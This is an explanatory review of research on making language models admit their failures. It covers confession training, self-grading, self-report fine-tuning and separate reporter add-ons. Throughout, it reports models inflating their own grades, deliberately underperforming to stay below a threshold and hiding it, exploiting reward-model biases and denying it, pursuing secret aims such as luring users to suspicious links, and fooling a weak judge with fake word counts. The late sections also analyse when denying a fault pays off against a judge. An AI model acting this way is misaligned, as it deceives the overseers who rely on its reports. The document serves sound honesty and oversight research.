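When a model fails at a task, it can admit the failure, say nothing about it or claim success. A reward for correct answers is the same in all three cases. Feng, Goodman and colleagues tested how such a reward affects admissions in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). They started with a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that admitted 68 per cent of its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, and trained it in 20 separate runs, rewarding only solved puzzles. In every run the model ended up solving between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Ten runs finished above the original 68 per cent and ten below.

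Rewarding correctness did not consistently raise or lower the admission rate, and small random differences in training had large effects. In the most extreme of eight tests, the researchers restarted training ten times from one state saved halfway through, changing only the random sampling that followed. The runs ended with admission rates between 11 and 88 per cent. The model's use of the phrase "Thanks for the question" varied just as widely when nothing in the training determined when to use it. When the model had learned to use the phrase only after a certain marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed that rule perfectly at the end of training.

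This suggests that admissions stay reliable only if something in the training favours them. Feng and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed answers, which made admissions much more consistent, but the small models solved fewer puzzles. Another option is to reward the admission itself.

### A second report with its own reward

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report on its own conduct, which they call a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

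1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward model scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
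4. This score affects only what the model learns about writing confessions. The reward for the answer stays the same, whatever the model confesses.

Suppose a model earns one point for a program that cheats on its tests and another for a confession that a judge accepts. If admitting the cheat made the model lose the first point, an honest report would leave it with one point and a successful denial with two. With separate rewards, admitting the cheat carries no penalty, so an honest report also leaves it with two. A denial that the judge believes still earns just as much, so the model has a positive reason to be honest only if the judge accepts true confessions more often than false ones.

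The judge does not need to be told in advance whether the model followed its instructions, so developers can train confessions on ordinary tasks, including those where they have no record of what the model did wrong.

### When a model's grade is its reward

Africa and Ting (2025) tested the opposite arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself the same way, but its reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In the control condition, it did not grade itself.

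A model that always gives itself the top grade receives a reward of 1 in every round. If honest grading earns at most r on average, with r below 1, the model loses an average of at least 1 − r in each round it grades honestly. Future rewards do not change this, because the top grade will be available in later rounds too.

The grades rose, as expected from this argument. On summaries, Llama's reward reached about 0.95 while the measured quality of its work stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control group. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. A model could inflate its grades and still do the task. Mistral, for example, did so while getting 75 per cent of the arithmetic right.

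When the grades did not affect the reward, they were still about 0.55 too high for summaries. Part of this gap may come from the quality measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the grades were about right or too low. Africa and Ting call this the "Honest" condition, but it lacked the reward for accurate grades that confession training adds.

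### What the model confessed to

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of all responses, including those with no violation. If a model misbehaved in 20 per cent of its responses, for example, this rate would mean that it failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations.

The 12 evaluations in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, factual accuracy and an impossible coding task. In 11 of them, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. VentureBeat describes a test in which the model would lose its knowledge if it scored above 50 per cent. It deliberately got half the questions wrong and hid this in its answer, but admitted in its confession that it had "sabotaged half of them".

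Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly right even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to identify the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. On the test for deliberate underperformance, however, the model gave fewer full confessions after training. In most of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. That motive is harder to check from the answer alone than the behaviour is.

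The researchers also gave confessions to the monitors that OpenAI had used to test written reasoning. Many of those tests check whether a hint or bias influenced an answer, and on many of them a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Confession training rewards a model for reporting whether it followed its instructions, and such a report doesn't necessarily reveal how the model reached its answer. But confessions still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning.

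### Errors the model may not recognise

Yona and colleagues interpret the OpenAI study as showing that models can learn to confess deliberate violations but not hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model's confidence is only a limited guide to whether its answer is right. A model that breaks a rule on purpose represents the violation, but a model that states a false date may represent it the same way as a true one, so it would have no recognized error to report.

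The published results only partly fit this reading. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives these averages over five evaluations:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to about 93 per cent of its hallucinations, but it also confessed falsely in about a fifth of the responses without a hallucination. These rates are approximate because the four figures add up to only 95.3 per cent.

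However, a high confession rate doesn't refute Yona and colleagues' explanation. The averages combine five sets of questions, and the model may have confessed whenever a question looked hard, without knowing which of its answers were wrong. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions.

Sam Marks of Anthropic questions whether confession training improved honesty. The evaluations gave the model an incentive to misbehave but no clear incentive to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the errors they examined, before or after the training. The model may therefore have become more thorough without becoming more honest.

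### Teaching a model to lie and then admit it

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested a related method, self-report fine-tuning, in a setting where the model did lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which the model answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them and falsely in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

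The researchers tested the model on four longer tasks. In each, a system prompt gave it a secret aim, such as getting a user to open a suspicious link, and told it to keep the aim confidential. They then asked whether it had hidden goals. The original model always said no. Training raised the detection score from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means the model admitted every secret aim and made no false admissions. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the secret aims.

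Marks argues that honesty training generalises only if it corrects lies that the model would otherwise tell. GPT-4.1 could already judge its answers to the training questions correctly 99 per cent of the time, so training it on honest admissions alone had little to correct. Li and colleagues found evidence for Marks's argument when they supplied the false first answers as text and trained the model only on the admissions. It then revealed no details in any of the four tasks. Training it only to give the false answers lowered the accuracy of its admissions from 99 to 72 per cent. The method seems to work by making the model less honest and then correcting this.

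Another experiment separated honesty from truth by using questions so difficult that GPT-4.1 always got them wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The researchers trained one copy to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contradicted what the model apparently believed. Most of the improvement on the secret aims disappeared in this copy, while a copy trained to call the wrong answer true kept much more of it. In this experiment, training a model to state its beliefs produced more honesty elsewhere than training it to make correct statements about its own answers.

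In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the false first answers reduce accuracy on factual questions. They used questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model trained by the original recipe got 43 per cent of them wrong and their own version got 48 per cent wrong, while the untrained model got 9 per cent wrong on a new attempt. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks when they prompted the model to reason step by step, so the damage seems to depend on the kind of question.

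Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. This lowered the error rate to 11 per cent, but the honesty carried over poorly. In one test, a prompt told the models to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. The model trained on answers it would never have given confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, compared with 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes.

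The method worked about equally poorly with wrong answers the model gave often and with ones it gave only occasionally. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the model believes its own mistakes and so training it to disown them does not teach honesty. The researchers have not established why the method worked poorly, and they tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run for each version.

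The secret aims were in the prompt, so the model could read them and needed no special access to its internal states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a goal acquired in training might be different, since a model could pursue it without being able to describe it.

### A reporter in separate weights

Confession training and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights that the model uses to answer. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) instead train an add-on that is switched off while the model answers. Developers then switch it on to review the response. Training the add-on to flag more problems or write longer reports cannot change the model's answers.

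Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training reviews. If it had seen only the responses, the reporter could have learned to imitate an outside reader, much like an evaluation simulator. Dietz and colleagues therefore generated responses under two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged misconduct, and told Claude Sonnet 4.5 which prompt was used for each response.

They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One of these biases favours responses that mention a country's population, even when it is irrelevant. Someone who had never heard of the bias would have little reason to find such a mention suspicious.

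| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean responses cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the add-on | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Add-on active while rereading the response | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Add-on active only after the response | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The reporter often named the invented bias in its review, so it was using knowledge that the model had learned to hide. But this does not show that it read the state that produced a particular response. The invented biases are stored in the model's weights, and the reporter could recognise their effects by rereading the text. The best version reread the text with the add-on switched on, so its activations differed from those that produced the original response. The version that kept the original activations detected fewer exploits. A similar version trained on the altered model's own responses detected 96.6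 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged more clean responses.

Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much the reporter relied on self-knowledge. They trained a Gemma model to review its own responses and found that swapping the system prompts between responses lowered its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. When they repeated this with responses from Qwen, which Gemma could not have remembered producing, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This estimate is rough because the two sets of responses may also have differed in how much the system prompt helped a reader.

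The method worked well on most kinds of misconduct that the reporter had not seen in training, but not on invented statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a statistic without representing it as false, which resembles Yona and colleagues' explanation for hallucinations.

### What the judge can check

In confession training, the model writes a second answer, which a second judge scores. Critics who replied to OpenAI's post objected that this judge can be as limited as the first. Suppose a model tampers with a measurement in a way that no reader would notice, then reports that nothing went wrong. The judge can't mark the confession down unless it finds the tampering. The model could act as an evaluation simulator for this judge, earning a high score by admitting small faults that the judge would notice and leaving out the serious one.

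Barak and colleagues at OpenAI reply that honesty is the easiest way for a model to get reward. They accept that models may be able to deceive the judge, but argue that a model that has cheated can usually point to the evidence, and that checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. Even if the judge believes false denials half the time, honesty gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

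This argument depends on both the chance a that the judge accepts a true admission and the chance d that it detects a false denial. The average reward is a for admitting the fault and 1 − d for denying it, so honesty earns more reward only if a is greater than 1 − d. The figures below are invented.

| Fault | Admission accepted (a) | Denial believed (1 − d) | Better-paid report |
|---|---|---|---|
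| Obvious cheat in a program | 95% | 50% | Admission |
| Subtle tampering | 90% | 99% | Denial |

Subtle tampering may be almost as easy to explain as an obvious cheat, but denying it earns more reward than admitting it because the judge would rarely detect it. If the model cannot tell which faults the judge will detect, however, it has to act on the average detection rate. If it expects the judge to detect 40 per cent of faults, denial has an expected reward of 0.6, and admission again earns more. This protection weakens as models get better at predicting what their judges will detect.

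OpenAI used a deliberately weak judge to test whether honest confession is the path of least resistance. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their real length, so the judge missed more and more failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed to nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that a confession can be harder to fake than the answer it describes. But a wrong word count is easy to check once the model points it out, so the experiment does not cover faults that the model can deny with little risk of being caught. OpenAI also did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward.

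The same comparison of payoffs predicted the outcome of experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026). Models judged whether computer programs were correct. A model earned b points for answering "correct", which was never checked, even if the program was faulty. It earned r points for answering "faulty", but only if it also gave an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability p, the honest verdict on a faulty program earns pr on average, so training should preserve that verdict when pr is greater than b.

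Across two coding models, several versions of a logic task and a test of school mathematics, honesty never collapsed in a run where pr started above b. When pr started below b, honesty usually collapsed, although some models stayed honest because training improved their ability to prove the honest verdict. In one logic task where honesty collapsed, a probe fitted before the training could still recover the right answer from the model's activations, so the reward had taught the model to give a verdict that contradicted what it represented internally.

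These verdicts concern programs and logic problems, not the model's own conduct, but a denial that the judge cannot check creates the same incentive as the unchecked verdict "correct". Developers could reward proven admissions more. In the subtle case above, raising that reward from 1 to 1.5 would make admission worth 1.35, while denial would still be worth 0.99. Too large a reward causes the opposite error, though. When Bottman and Oblomkov set pr at three times b, both coding models called about half of the correct programs faulty. An equally large confession reward might teach a model to confess to things it had not done.

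Developers could also plant faults and tell the judge about them. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar approach, in which the person who planned the tampering would label the data. A model trained this way might report other hidden faults too, but it could learn to admit only the kinds that developers know how to plant.
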